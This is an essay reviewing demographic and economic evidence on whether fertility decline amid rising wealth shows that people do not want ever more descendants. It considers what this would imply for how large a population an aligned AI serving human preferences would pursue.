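# Fertility decline with rising wealth as evidence on whether people want ever more descendants

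## The argument from falling fertility

Since about 1800 most of the world has grown much richer, and in nearly every country people now have fewer children than their great-grandparents did. This fall in births is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, a society's change from high death and birth rates to low ones. It also bears on how large a future population people would choose if they could afford almost anything. If people with more money do not choose to have more children, humans may have little desire for ever more descendants, and an artificial intelligence that served human wishes would have little reason to fill the galaxy with people.

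The argument seldom appears whole. Demographers supply some of its steps, economists others, and essayists on the long-term future the rest. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Over the past two centuries people became many times richer.
2. They did not use the new wealth to have more children. Mostly they had fewer.
3. Anyone who wanted ever more descendants would have used it that way.
4. So people, or nearly all of them, do not want ever more descendants.
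5. An aligned AI would pursue what people want.
6. So an aligned AI would not seek a vast population.

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) comes closest to making the whole argument, though only in passing. Barnett asks whether AIs that share human preferences would create more conscious beings than AIs that do not. He thinks the case that they would is weak, because the desire for children is becoming less common worldwide and, apart from that desire, most people express no strong wish to add new minds to the universe. His conclusion is hedged and comparative, and much weaker than the sixth step above.

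The historical premises seem broadly right. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that world output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, which amounts to about a sevenfold increase. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that fertility has dropped below two children per woman in nearly all rich countries and is falling in the few countries where it is still high.

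Rising wealth and falling fertility are not independent, though. *Slouching Towards Utopia*, a history by the economist Brad DeLong that Asia Times cites on this point, documents that falling fertility kept population growth from cancelling out the gains of industry. A society that turned all its extra income into extra people would never have become rich per head. So part of the link between wealth and small families is close to arithmetic, and that part is not evidence about how many descendants people want.

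### Reading wants from choices

The step from what people did to what they wanted relies on revealed preference, the economist's method of inferring preferences from choices. In its simplest form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a person who chooses X when Y was also available ranks X at least as high as Y. For example, someone who takes an apple from a bowl that also holds an orange ranks the apple at least as high as the orange.

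The options available to a couple matter a great deal in interpreting how many children they have. A couple who stop at two instead of having five also avoid the smaller home, lost years of pay and broken nights that three more would bring. Their choice ranks these whole packages, so it doesn't show what they would do if the packages changed.

Beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that many choices, such as the choice of a degree, depend on what people expect to follow from them as well as on what people like. A couple who expect hard times may stop at two children even though they wish for four. Another objection in the same literature is that people can have preferences between things nobody gets to choose between, such as two versions of Paradise. This seems especially awkward for claims about population, because no one has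 ever had to choose between a world of ten billion people and a world of ten trillion.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that recent philosophical defences of revealed preference theory fail. The argument from fertility could still hold, because it does not assume that preferences are just patterns of choice. It does assume that choices are reasonably good evidence of what people want, and that this evidence still applies at levels of wealth far beyond any on record.

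The argument needs a further premise to get from what people want to what an AI would do. An aligned AI is usually said to pursue what the people it serves want, but "want" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Birth rates are evidence mainly about revealed preferences. Ideal preferences, the ones people would hold with full information and clear thinking, could be for more children or for fewer. Gabriel also argues that existing choices cannot by themselves settle what AI ought to do, since people can choose wrongly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that AI should align with human preferences at all. If they are right, the argument could be correct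 about what people want without showing what a well-designed AI would do.

### Capped, bounded, logarithmic and linear tastes

Whether it is surprising that wealthy people have small families depends on how much another child adds to what they already have.

A preference is *satiable* if a limited amount fully or almost fully meets it, so that further resources add little. The extreme case is a capped preference, where someone whose cap is two children gains nothing from a third. A preference is *bounded* if its value has a ceiling, though each further unit may still add a little. With a *logarithmic* preference, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 200 children to 400 adds as much value as going from two to four. With a *linear* preference, each further unit adds as much as the last. Logarithmic and linear preferences are both *scale-seeking*, meaning that people who have them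 always want more and would spend large new resources on getting it.

Suppose a woman has lifetime resources of 100 units and each child costs 10. She has two children and spends the other 80 units on everything else, and her utility from that other spending grows with its logarithm. Then her resources rise a hundredfold, to 10,000, while a child still costs 10. At one doubling every 35 years, this rise would take about 230 years.

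If her taste for children is capped at two, she has two children and spends 9,980 units on other things. If it is logarithmic, she spends a fifth of her resources on children however much she has, and a fifth of 10,000 units pays for 200 children. If it is linear, she buys other things only until ten more units' worth of them would be worth less to her than one more child. She had already reached that point at 80 units, so every further unit goes to children, and she has 992.

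Suppose the taste for children is bounded but has no sharp cap, so that the value of *n* children is proportional to −1/*n*, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. The third child then adds fifteen times as much value as the tenth. Even so, when the woman is a hundred times richer she chooses about 22 children, because extra spending on other things is worth so much less to her. Flat fertility at a fixed price would therefore suggest that the taste for children runs out almost completely after a few, which is a stronger condition than being bounded.

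All this assumed that the price of a child stayed put. That price is everything parents give up for one more child, including time and lost earnings, and an hour of a parent's time costs more when wages are higher. Write *W* for resources, *p* for the price of a child and *v*(*n*) for the value of *n* children. The woman picks *n* to make

*v*(*n*) + *b* · log(*W* − *pn*)

as large as possible, where *b* is the weight she puts on other things. The second term equals *b* · log *p* + *b* · log(*W*/*p* − *n*). Since log *p* does not depend on how many children she has, her choice depends only on the ratio of resources to price. If both rise a hundredfold the ratio stays at ten, and she has two children whatever the shape of her taste.

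| Taste for children | At the start | Resources ×100, same price | Resources and price both ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bounded (−1/*n*) | 2 | about 22 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Linear | 2 | 992 | 2 |

The last column is the main difficulty for the argument. No society has responded to wealth with families of 22, let alone 200, so either people's desire for children is more or less capped or the price of a child rose along with wealth. We cannot tell which from the birth rate alone, because if the price keeps pace with wealth, a woman who would spend nearly all of a fortune on children has as many as a woman who wants only two. Neither explanation, in this simple form, accounts for a fall in fertility. Fertility falls only if the price rises faster than wealth, the cap comes down, or parents gain the means to avoid births they never wanted.

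Comparing people of different incomes also does not easily settle whether money is the main reason for low fertility. In a podcast conversation with Rodriguez, Wiblin argues that it cannot be, because richer people do not have many more children. This is a fair reply to the claim that couples cannot afford a third child. But richer people usually earn more per hour, so many of them also give up more income when they take time to raise a child.

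It also matters how a very advanced economy would change the price. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner imagines a world where robots do almost all the work and everyone lives more or less like a billionaire, but he declines to predict its birth rate. Births might fall further because people have so many other pleasures, or technology might make raising children so cheap and enjoyable that large families become the centre of life. If the price did collapse, the middle column of the table would apply, and there the shape of people's taste makes an enormous difference.

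Children are also only one of the things people want. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that when people decide deliberately how to use very large resources, most of those resources will go to the preferences that satiate most slowly. The woman with the linear taste, for example, spends over 99 per cent of her wealth on children when she has 10,000 units. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most self-interested wants satiate quickly, but that some need not. A person might, for instance, value 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. A limit on how many children people want would therefore not rule out a desire for ever more of something else, which could involve a great many minds.

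### Why the shape of the preference matters

The stakes come from the size of the universe. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, enough over time for something like 10³⁵ biological human lives. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares the best future that humanity could feasibly reach with a "common-sense utopia", a solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in twenty billion of the possible value, and a future confined to one solar system would achieve practically none of it. If value has a low ceiling, the common-sense utopia might score 0.8 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, which means that a guarantee of it would be as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best future with extinction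 otherwise. The 0.8 is an illustration, and Forethought doubts that many plausible moral views would rate the common-sense utopia so highly, partly because views with a ceiling can become extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. These scores measure moral value, which may grow with resources quite differently from how well people's wants are satisfied. This difference makes the argument worth settling, because an AI that served satiable wants might stop at the common-sense utopia with everyone content, and on a linear view of value almost everything would have been lost.

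### Children, descendants and people

The argument can slide between several wants that have little to do with one another.

Wanting children usually means wanting to raise them, know them and love them. Two or three children may fully satisfy that wish, and even a billionaire would run out of time and attention for more well before running out of money. Birth rates bear most directly on this wish, but they reflect only how many children people choose to have given the money and time that raising them takes.

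Parents who want many descendants control very little of how many they eventually have. If everyone in a line has two children, and no branches intermarry, the tenth generation has 1,024 members. If the founder has three children and every later generation still has two, it has 1,536. If every generation has three, it has 59,049. Nearly all the growth depends on the choices of later generations. Someone could care a lot about having many descendants over many generations and still see little point in a third child, or prefer to put the effort into making the two they have rich and healthy enough to raise families of their own.

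Wanting a world with many people is a separate desire, because the people need not be one's own descendants. A childless person can have it, as can a supporter of the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in sum. Family size is very weak evidence of this desire. One birth changes a population of more than eight billion by almost nothing, so wanting a fuller world gives a couple hardly any more reason to have a third child. There are other reasons to doubt that the desire is common. Barnett thinks few people have it, and Forethought holds that people today do not find it intuitive that a larger society would be better, other things equal, even if everyone in it were glad to be alive. But these are claims about moral opinion and would need evidence about moral opinion to support them.

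A vast population could also arise without anybody wanting one for its own sake. Barnett notes that people seem to create conscious beings most often for some other purpose, such as eating meat. He expects that in a future with aligned AI, the number of conscious machines would depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to make and run than unconscious ones for producing what people buy. If he is right, an AI serving people who wanted two children each and a great many goods might create an enormous number of conscious machines as workers.

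## How fertility fell as countries grew richer

In a typical demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later. In between, the population grows fast because parents still have many children and more of them survive. Demographers usually measure fertility by the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years and gave birth at a given year's rates for each age. *Replacement level*, the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself, is about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young.

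Sweden has the world's oldest national vital statistics, so its transition is unusually easy to follow. Around 1800, according to Vogl's *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (2026), a newborn Swede could expect to live 32 years, more than one baby in four died within a year, and women had about 4.5 children each. By 1900 life expectancy had reached 52, but the total fertility rate had been falling steadily for only twenty years. It fell by 1.7 children between 1900 and 1950 and by another 0.7 by 2000, to about 1.5.

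Britain went through the same stages. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) fits straight-line declines to each country's birth and death rates. In its fit for Britain, the death rate falls from 1793 to 1961 and the birth rate from 1884 to 1939. South Korea's fertility fell much faster, from around six births per woman in the 1950s to fewer than one in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Fertility Rate*. France is the main exception, because its birth rate began to fall many decades before its death rate did.

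### Births and surviving children

Where many children die young, parents who want two grown children may need three or four births. People who want descendants want children who survive, so the fall in births overstates any change in how many descendants people chose to have.

In France, the fall in births greatly overstated the fall in surviving children. Sánchez-Barricarte (2018), in *Historical reproductive patterns in developed countries*, multiplied the total fertility rate by the chance of living to 25. Between 1800 and 1970, births per woman fell by 46 per cent but surviving children per woman fell by only 1.5 per cent, which implies that the chance of reaching 25 rose by about four-fifths. The fall in surviving children was so small partly because 1970 came at the end of the post-war baby boom. Surviving children per married woman fell by 22 per cent, and earlier or more common marriage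 accounts for most of the difference between the two figures. Child mortality was already low by 1970, so almost all of the later fall in French fertility, to 1.64 births per woman in 2023, was a fall in surviving children.

Fertility in Sweden fell in two stages. Vogl calculates that by 1917 births had fallen just enough to cancel the effect of longer lives on population growth. Until then, Swedish parents had fewer children but raised roughly as many, because more of them survived, and after 1917 they also raised fewer.

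Worldwide, most of the fall in fertility remains after allowing for mortality. Skirbekk and Spoorenberg (2025), in *The role of mortality in fertility transition studies*, count only children who live long enough to become parents. By their figures, births per woman peaked in 1963 at 5.3 and surviving children at 4.1. By 2023 births had fallen 57 per cent, to about 2.3, and surviving children 48 per cent, to 2.13. Better survival therefore accounts for about a sixth of the fall in births since the peak. Measured from 1950, when 3.36 children per woman survived, the fall in surviving children is only 37 per cent, because falling child mortality raised their number until 1963.

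In South Korea, the number of surviving children per woman fell sharply under almost any assumption about child mortality. Even if a third of the children born there in the 1950s had died before growing up, women would have raised four each on average, compared with 0.72 births per woman in 2023. By contrast, Skirbekk and Spoorenberg find seven countries, including Angola, Chad, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the number of surviving children has not yet begun to fall.

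The 1963 peak was very unusual. World population grew slowly until about the eighteenth century, and women in a population that hardly grows have, on average, only slightly more than two surviving children. Today's figure of 2.13 is therefore close to what was normal for most of history. People today are far richer than their distant ancestors but raise about as many children, even though poverty and disease no longer hold the number down. This seems to me a better statement of the historical premise than the fall in births.

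Vogl reports a rough consensus that falling child mortality led parents to have fewer births but did not reduce the number of surviving children. When Sweden introduced the smallpox vaccine, births fell but the number of surviving children did not. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Indonesian women who had lost a child went on to have more births, as did women in communities where many children had died. The replacement births suggest that these parents were aiming for a certain number of children rather than having as many as they could. That is evidence against the idea that they wanted ever more children, given what it cost to raise them. But something else must explain why the number of surviving children later fell below its earlier level.

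### When wealth went with more surviving children

Before the Industrial Revolution, richer people in England seem to have raised more children than poorer people. Clark and Hamilton tested this in *Survival of the Richest* (2006) using men's wills, which usually name the surviving children and give a good idea of what the man owned. In wills from 1585 to 1638, the richest men had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest.

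Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended the method to 14,865 men who died between 1500 and 1914, mostly in Surrey, Essex and Suffolk. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth left 4.2 surviving children on average and the poorest tenth 2.4. Among those who married between 1780 and 1879 the average was about 3.2 at every level of wealth. Parish registers allowed Clark and Cummins to estimate births as well, for men outside London:

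| Wealth | Births, married before 1780 | Surviving children | Births, married 1780–1879 | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 4.23 | 2.54 | 4.74 | 2.99 |
| Middle third | 4.87 | 3.21 | 4.28 | 3.00 |
| Richest third | 5.76 | 3.86 | 4.24 | 3.10 |

The early advantage of the rich came mainly from wives who gave birth at shorter intervals and went on having children to a later age. Better survival explains only about a tenth of it, and rich men's brides were no younger. Then, within a few decades, the richest third cut their births by about one and a half per marriage, while the poorest third had half a birth more. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the national figures, so English fertility looked stable until its general decline about a century later.

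Older men had more time to gather both wealth and children, which could produce a link between the two without either causing the other. Clark and Cummins find that allowing for age at death reduces the advantage of the richest tenth over the poorest from 75 to 60 per cent, so age cannot be the main explanation. De La Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf raise a more serious challenge in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*. They argue that the elite married less and were more often childless, and that the poor reproduced as much as the elite once these people are counted. In the wills, however, about 12 per cent of the richest men appear never to have married, against about 20 per cent of the poorest. The advantage of the rich as a class is therefore in doubt, but the dispute is mainly over who married and had any children at all, and it has less bearing on what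 married fathers did with their money.

If the link among married men is real, the tendency of richer people to have smaller families is not fixed by human nature. For several centuries, richer married men had more children who reached adulthood, and that link disappeared among people who had not become poor.

Even before 1780, however, wealth had only a modest effect on how many children men left. The richest third drew about thirty times as much income from their assets as the poorest third, but left only about 50% more children. Poor men lived mainly on their wages, so the difference in total income was much smaller. If every man also earned an average wage, it would have been about fivefold, still far larger than the difference in children. Biology explains some of this, because a woman who married at 25 had perhaps twenty fertile years, but the wills give no sign that rich men left descendants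 in proportion to their wealth.

### Why income alone does not fit the dates

Fertility didn't always fall first in the countries that grew rich first, which suggests that rising income alone didn't cause the decline. Births fell earlier in France than in England, although France wasn't the first to industrialise. The French decline began around Paris in the late eighteenth century and spread gradually to neighbouring regions.

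The Princeton European Fertility Project, a large study of provincial records carried out in the 1960s and 1970s, found that industrialisation and child mortality were each at most weakly related to fertility across the regions of Europe. Many social demographers concluded that new ideas about family size mattered more than living standards. Economists later criticised the project's statistical methods and found larger effects of economic change.

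Vogl thinks the two camps have since moved closer together. On this view, economic change altered how many children it made sense to have, while culture affected when and where people adjusted. Recent work on France fits this view fairly well. Fertility fell earliest in the departments that became secular earliest, and the first declines were concentrated in municipalities that the Revolution had forced to change their inheritance rules. Secularization and new inheritance rules could both shift the birth rate without anyone becoming richer.

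Fernández-Villaverde and Guner looked for an income threshold in a much larger set of countries. Fertility declines that began before 1870 started at an average income of about $1,760 per person, in 2011 dollars. The average was about $2,840 for declines that began between 1960 and 1990, but only $1,371 for those that began after 1990. They then tried to predict the year each country's decline would begin. Income alone predicted it poorly, scoring 0.08 on a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over a constant rate. Adding the number of countries where fertility was already falling raised the score to 0.36, and countries close in both geography and language had the strongest influence.

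Some researchers think fertility decline spread from country to country through ideas, and it may well have. But the number of countries with falling fertility also rose over time, so it could be a proxy for anything else that spread over the same years, such as schooling or contraception. Evidence from within countries makes the role of ideas more convincing. In Brazil, fertility fell faster in areas once they began to receive television programmes that showed small families.

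American fertility rose during the baby boom, between the 1940s and the 1960s, when the country was already rich by historical standards and getting richer. This contradicts both the theory that more income always means fewer children and the theory that tastes shifted permanently towards small families.

Better birth control, which would have let people have the small families they already wanted, does not seem to explain most of the decline. Most of the fall in Western fertility came before modern contraceptives were widely available. In a recent randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women have about five children each, free contraception had no effect on births. Broader family planning programmes in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi did reduce births moderately, perhaps because they also persuaded people to want smaller families. Across countries and over time, fertility has followed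 the number of children women say they want quite closely. So most of the decline seems to reflect parents' choices, which depended on the cost of raising a child as well as on their preferences.

### Fertility today

In its newest full revision, *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations estimates the world's total fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. It projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

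Some economists think these figures are too high. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement, which they put at about 2.2 children per woman for the world because more children die in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. They and the UN disagree only slightly about today's rate, and even the UN's figure is very close to replacement. Their projections differ mostly because they disagree about how much further fertility will fall.

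Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. India's rate is 1.9 children per woman, according to Eastern Mirror's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that fertility is lower in Thailand than in Europe, and lower in Mexico City, Bogotá and Santiago than in Tokyo. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so fertility can fall before people become rich.

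The fertility rate in the United States has fallen to a record low of 1.6 births per woman, as Chamie reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). Some other rich countries have even lower rates. Singapore's fell to 0.87 in 2025, and South Korea's is still only about 0.8 after rising for two years in a row.

### The claimed recovery at high development

For a while it looked as though fertility might recover once countries became rich enough. *Advances in Development Reverse Fertility Declines* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2009) made the case by comparing fertility with the human development index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. More development went with fewer births up to a high level of development, but with somewhat more births above that level in data up to 2005.

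This recovery in fertility would have weakened the claim that richer people choose fewer children, but it would have given little support to the idea that they want ever more. Fertility rose from very low levels back towards two children per woman, and nothing in the recovery suggested that it would reach four or five in still richer countries.

Later data have been unkind to the claim. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner compare total fertility rates in 2010 and 2023 for countries that were already at or below 2.1:

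| Country | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Norway | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |

The Nordic countries had looked like good examples of highly developed countries with near-replacement fertility. Finland's fertility rate then fell by almost a third in thirteen years, and Sweden's and Norway's fell by more than a quarter. All three remained among the world's most developed countries throughout.

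Changes in when women have children make both the rise and the fall harder to interpret. If women put off having children, the total fertility rate drops for as long as the delay keeps growing, even if every woman eventually has as many children as her mother did. When the delay stops growing, the rate recovers. This may explain some of the earlier recovery, and new postponement may explain some of the recent fall. *Completed fertility*, the number of children that people past childbearing age have had, isn't distorted by these delays, but it is only known once women reach their forties. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, also stress the difference between how many children a generation has over its lifetime and how many a single year's rates imply.

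Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick allow for at most a small rebound from changes in the timing of births, unless society changes greatly. They guess that northern Europe might hold near 1.5 births per woman and that East Asia will probably stay near 1. They also think the richest countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, though even that would be below replacement. So a weak version of the recovery claim could still hold as a comparison between countries.

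### From national averages to individual tastes

Besides mixing taste with price, a country's birth rate can mislead about what individual people want.

A country's average fertility can fall a lot even when people want children almost as much as before. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that this is because children come in whole numbers. Suppose half the women in a country are almost indifferent between one child and two, and a rise in rents leads all of them to choose one. The national rate falls by half a child, for example from 1.9 to 1.4, although nobody's wishes have changed.

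Average fertility can stay the same while the fertility of different groups changes, as in England after 1780, when the rich were having fewer children and the poor more. A link between income and fertility across countries does not show what a particular couple would do with more money, because countries also differ in religion, schooling, marriage and the work open to women, and all of these tend to change as a country grows richer.

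Family size also varies around the average. Of American women born in 1971, about a third had two children, a fifth had one, a fifth had three, and roughly a quarter had none or at least four. People with unusually strong wishes for descendants would be among those with four or more, alongside people who had large families for other reasons. They would be almost impossible to detect in the national rate. If one woman in a thousand had ten children instead of two, the average would rise by only 0.008 children per woman.

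## Why higher wages can lower fertility without a change in taste

If the cost of a child rises as fast as wealth, families can stay small even though parents would always have liked more children. The cost may rise this way because raising children takes time that parents could have spent earning. Economists have based much of their theory of family size on this idea since the 1960s.

### A model in which children cost time

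Suppose a parent cares about consumption *c* and the number of children *n*, and chooses both to make

(1 − γ) · log *c* + γ · log *n*

as large as possible, where γ is the weight she puts on children. Each child takes a share φ of her working life. Her pay for a lifetime of full-time work is *w*, and she also has unearned income *v*, such as an inheritance. She works whenever she is not raising children, so her consumption is

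*c* = *w*(1 − φ*n*) + *v*.

This rearranges to *c* + φ*wn* = *w* + *v*. The right-hand side is what she would have if she worked full time and had no children, and φ*w* is the pay she gives up for each child. As before, a logarithmic taste means that she spends a fixed share of her resources on children, here γ. So φ*wn* = γ(*w* + *v*), and therefore

*n* = (γ/φ)(1 + *v*/*w*).

Let γ be 0.2 and φ be 0.1. With no unearned income, she has two children at any wage, because the price of a child rises in proportion to her pay. If her unearned income equals her lifetime pay, she has four children. If it is a hundred times her lifetime pay, the formula gives 202.

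She could not raise 202 children herself, because each child takes a tenth of a working life and ten would take up all her time. She reaches that limit once her unearned income is four times her lifetime pay. The figure of 202 is correct only if she can hire carers at her own wage and is as happy with their care as with her own.

Even if a woman always wants more descendants, we can't tell this from how many children she has as her wages rise, because higher wages also make her time more expensive. Unearned wealth is a better test because it gives parents more to spend without having this effect, so lottery winners are more informative than well-paid professionals.

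### Why fertility might fall

Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, derive a formula of the same form and then examine what else must hold for better-paid people to have fewer children, as they long did in the United States. American women born between 1826 and 1830 had 5.59 children on average, and their husbands' occupations paid about $4,150 a year in 2000 dollars. For women born between 1956 and 1960, the figures were 1.80 children and about $54,500. Among women born at about the same time, those whose husbands earned 10 per cent more typically had about 3 per cent fewer children, though the difference is smaller in recent generations.

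In the model above, fertility stays level as pay rises because two effects cancel exactly. Higher pay lets people afford more of everything, including children, but it also makes children more expensive relative to other things. If parents are somewhat more willing to substitute consumption for children than the logarithmic model assumes, the second effect is larger and fertility falls. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. By Jones and colleagues' formula, an elasticity of about 1.3 would produce the historical pattern of 3 per cent fewer children for 10 per cent more income.

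In that version of the model, the value of *n* children grows roughly as *n* to the power 0.23. It has no ceiling and, for very large families, grows faster than the logarithm. A parent with this taste who received a windfall would still have children in proportion to her total resources. So births can fall steadily as wages rise, even though the desire for children is stronger at large numbers than in the logarithmic model.

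The same elasticity, applied to the thirteenfold rise in American incomes, would lower fertility from 5.59 to about 2.6. The rest of the fall, to 1.80, would need another cause. Jones and colleagues had no direct estimate of the elasticity and called for one, so the calculation shows only that unchanged tastes could account for much of the decline.

Women's pay could explain another part of it. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, in *The economics of fertility*, a survey of the field from 2023, consider a couple in which the wife does all the childcare. The husband's pay then plays the part of unearned income, and in the notation used here

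*n* = (γ/φ)(1 + husband's pay / wife's pay).

The bracket equals 3 when women earn half as much as men and 2.25 when they earn 80 per cent as much. Over roughly a century, American women's full-time pay rose from less than half of men's to about 80 per cent, which in this model lowers fertility by a quarter. Fully equal pay would lower it by a third in total. This effect is large for a model with fixed tastes, but too small to explain the whole fall since the nineteenth century. Doepke and colleagues add that studies isolating a change in men's income usually find that births rise with it, as the formula implies.

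Women's wages may also help explain the baby boom. During the Second World War many American women took jobs and kept them afterwards. In one account that the survey describes, younger women then faced more competition for work, earned less, and married and had children earlier. Allied countries that had brought women into work had larger baby booms than neutral countries. The evidence from individual American states is weaker, because some results disappear once researchers account for differences in the states' earlier trends. Other economists credit household appliances, which would have reduced the time needed to raise children, and safer childbirth, which would have reduced the risk of having them.

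The number of children people want may also affect their pay. People who want few children have more reason to invest in a career, and so end up with higher pay. Jones and colleagues find that this produces the negative link between pay and family size without any special assumption about substitution. They cite a study of American parents with two children of the same sex, who are more likely to want a third. These parents worked less and earned less even before a third child arrived.

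If this explanation is right, high and low earners differ partly in their tastes, so the small families of high earners are weak evidence of what everyone else would do with the same pay. But the explanation does not account for the decline over time unless tastes for children also weakened from one generation to the next.

### When parents can hire care

Nannies are a problem for the time-cost theory. A parent who earns more than a nanny can hire one, and a child then costs the nanny's wage, however much the parent earns. With a logarithmic taste, the number of children should then rise in proportion to income. Jones and colleagues found no such upturn in the American data. They suggest that nannies may need supervision, or that parents may want to spend the time with their children themselves. In either case, a nanny would not fully replace the parent's own time, which would still limit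 family size.

In more recent data, fertility no longer falls as income rises in many rich countries. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the correlation between income per head and fertility turned from negative to positive in 1987. Doepke and colleagues, who report these findings, think the spread of paid childcare is part of the reason. In American cities where immigration made childcare and housekeeping cheaper, women with degrees had more children, which suggests that the price of care matters.

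Economists disagree about whether the most educated women now have larger families. Doepke and colleagues find an upturn in fertility among American women with postgraduate degrees, using a measure that projects from current birth rates. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, finds no sign of it in the number of children that women born in the 1980s have had.

This newer pattern seems to me harder than the old one to reconcile with a taste for ever more descendants. Where parents can buy most of the care, a couple with twice the income should have twice as many children if their taste is logarithmic, and no rich country shows anything close to that. Perhaps the taste does run out. But well-paid parents still spend a lot of time on their children, so much of the cost of a child still rises with their pay, and they may also choose to spend more on each child.

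### Fewer children with more spent on each

Parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. Economists call the results of this spending, such as schooling and health, child "quality". If parents spend *s* on each of *n* children, they spend *s* times *n* in total. Better schooling therefore costs more for a larger family, and another child costs more for parents who have chosen expensive schooling. Gary Becker introduced the idea in 1960 and developed it with H. Gregg Lewis in 1973.

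Jones and colleagues recount that in 1960 Becker compared children with durable goods such as cars. Richer people buy better cars but not fewer of them, so he expected them to spend much more on each child and to have slightly more children as well. In the data, richer people had fewer children, which he attributed to unequal knowledge of contraception rather than to parents choosing quality. Jones and colleagues confirm that letting parents choose quality does not by itself make fertility fall as income rises.

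Fertility does fall with income if children have some abilities without any schooling. In a model that Doepke and colleagues present, a child's skills equal (θ + *e*) raised to the power ρ. Here θ is what a child can do unschooled, *e* is the schooling that parents buy at price *p*, and ρ measures how well schooling pays. Parents who buy some schooling then choose

*n* = γ(1 − ρ) / (φ − *p*θ/*w*).

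Let γ be 0.4, φ 0.1 and ρ 0.5. Parents with low pay buy no schooling and have four children. Above a certain level of pay, parents begin to buy schooling and fertility falls. At ten times that level they have 2.1 children, and they never have fewer than two, however high their pay rises. Higher pay makes the time each child needs more expensive relative to schooling, so parents have fewer children and buy more schooling for each.

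This looks a lot like a demographic transition, although tastes stay the same. A windfall that left pay unchanged would instead raise fertility. Parents in this model would spend the same on each child's schooling and have children in proportion to their total resources, given the same assumption about hired care as before.

The example holds the price of schooling fixed while pay rises. That is reasonable for comparing families in one country, but over time teachers' pay rises along with everyone else's. If *p* and *w* grow at the same rate, fertility in the model does not change. Fertility then falls over time only if schooling becomes more worthwhile, as may have happened when industry began to need more skilled workers.

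Twin births can be used to test the trade-off because they give some families an unplanned extra child. Children in these families received less schooling in India and China, but the effect was negligible in Norway and Israel. Doepke and colleagues think public education and the end of child labour have removed much of the trade-off in rich countries, where families no longer lose a child's earnings by sending the child to school. The theory therefore seems to explain more of the historical decline than of today's low birth rates. South Korea may be an exception, since parents there spend heavily on tutors to get their children into good universities. Goldin finds the South Korean case compelling but thinks the evidence for the United States is less clear.

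### Parents who care about their children's welfare

In the models so far, parents value children in themselves. In work published in 1988 and 1989, Robert Barro and Becker instead assumed that parents value their children's welfare. The children in turn value the welfare of their own children, so a parent today indirectly cares about every later generation. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones contrasts this altruistic approach with "warm-glow" models, in which parents care about how many children they have.

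A parent's welfare in the Barro–Becker model is

*U* = *u*(*c*) + *a* · *n*^η · *U*(child),

where *a* is the weight on the next generation and *U*(child) is the welfare of each child. The exponent η determines how quickly the value of further children diminishes. If η were 1, the preference would be linear. Barro and Becker assumed that it lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0.5, four equally well-off children count twice as much as one, and a hundred count ten times as much. Each further child adds less, but the total has no ceiling. The same holds further down the line, where doubling the number of descendants in a generation, at the same standard of living, multiplies that generation's value by 2^η.

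In another version, which fits standard models of economic growth better, welfare is a negative number that rises towards zero as people consume more. The exponent is then negative too. If it is −1, the taste for children is −1/*n*, the bounded one in the earlier table. Jones and colleagues report that only this second kind of welfare function lets the model reproduce the fertility decline of the past two centuries as a response to faster growth and lower mortality.

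This is slight evidence for a ceiling. But economists chose the exponent to make the model work and fit economic data, and nobody measured it by observing how parents value a tenth or hundredth child.

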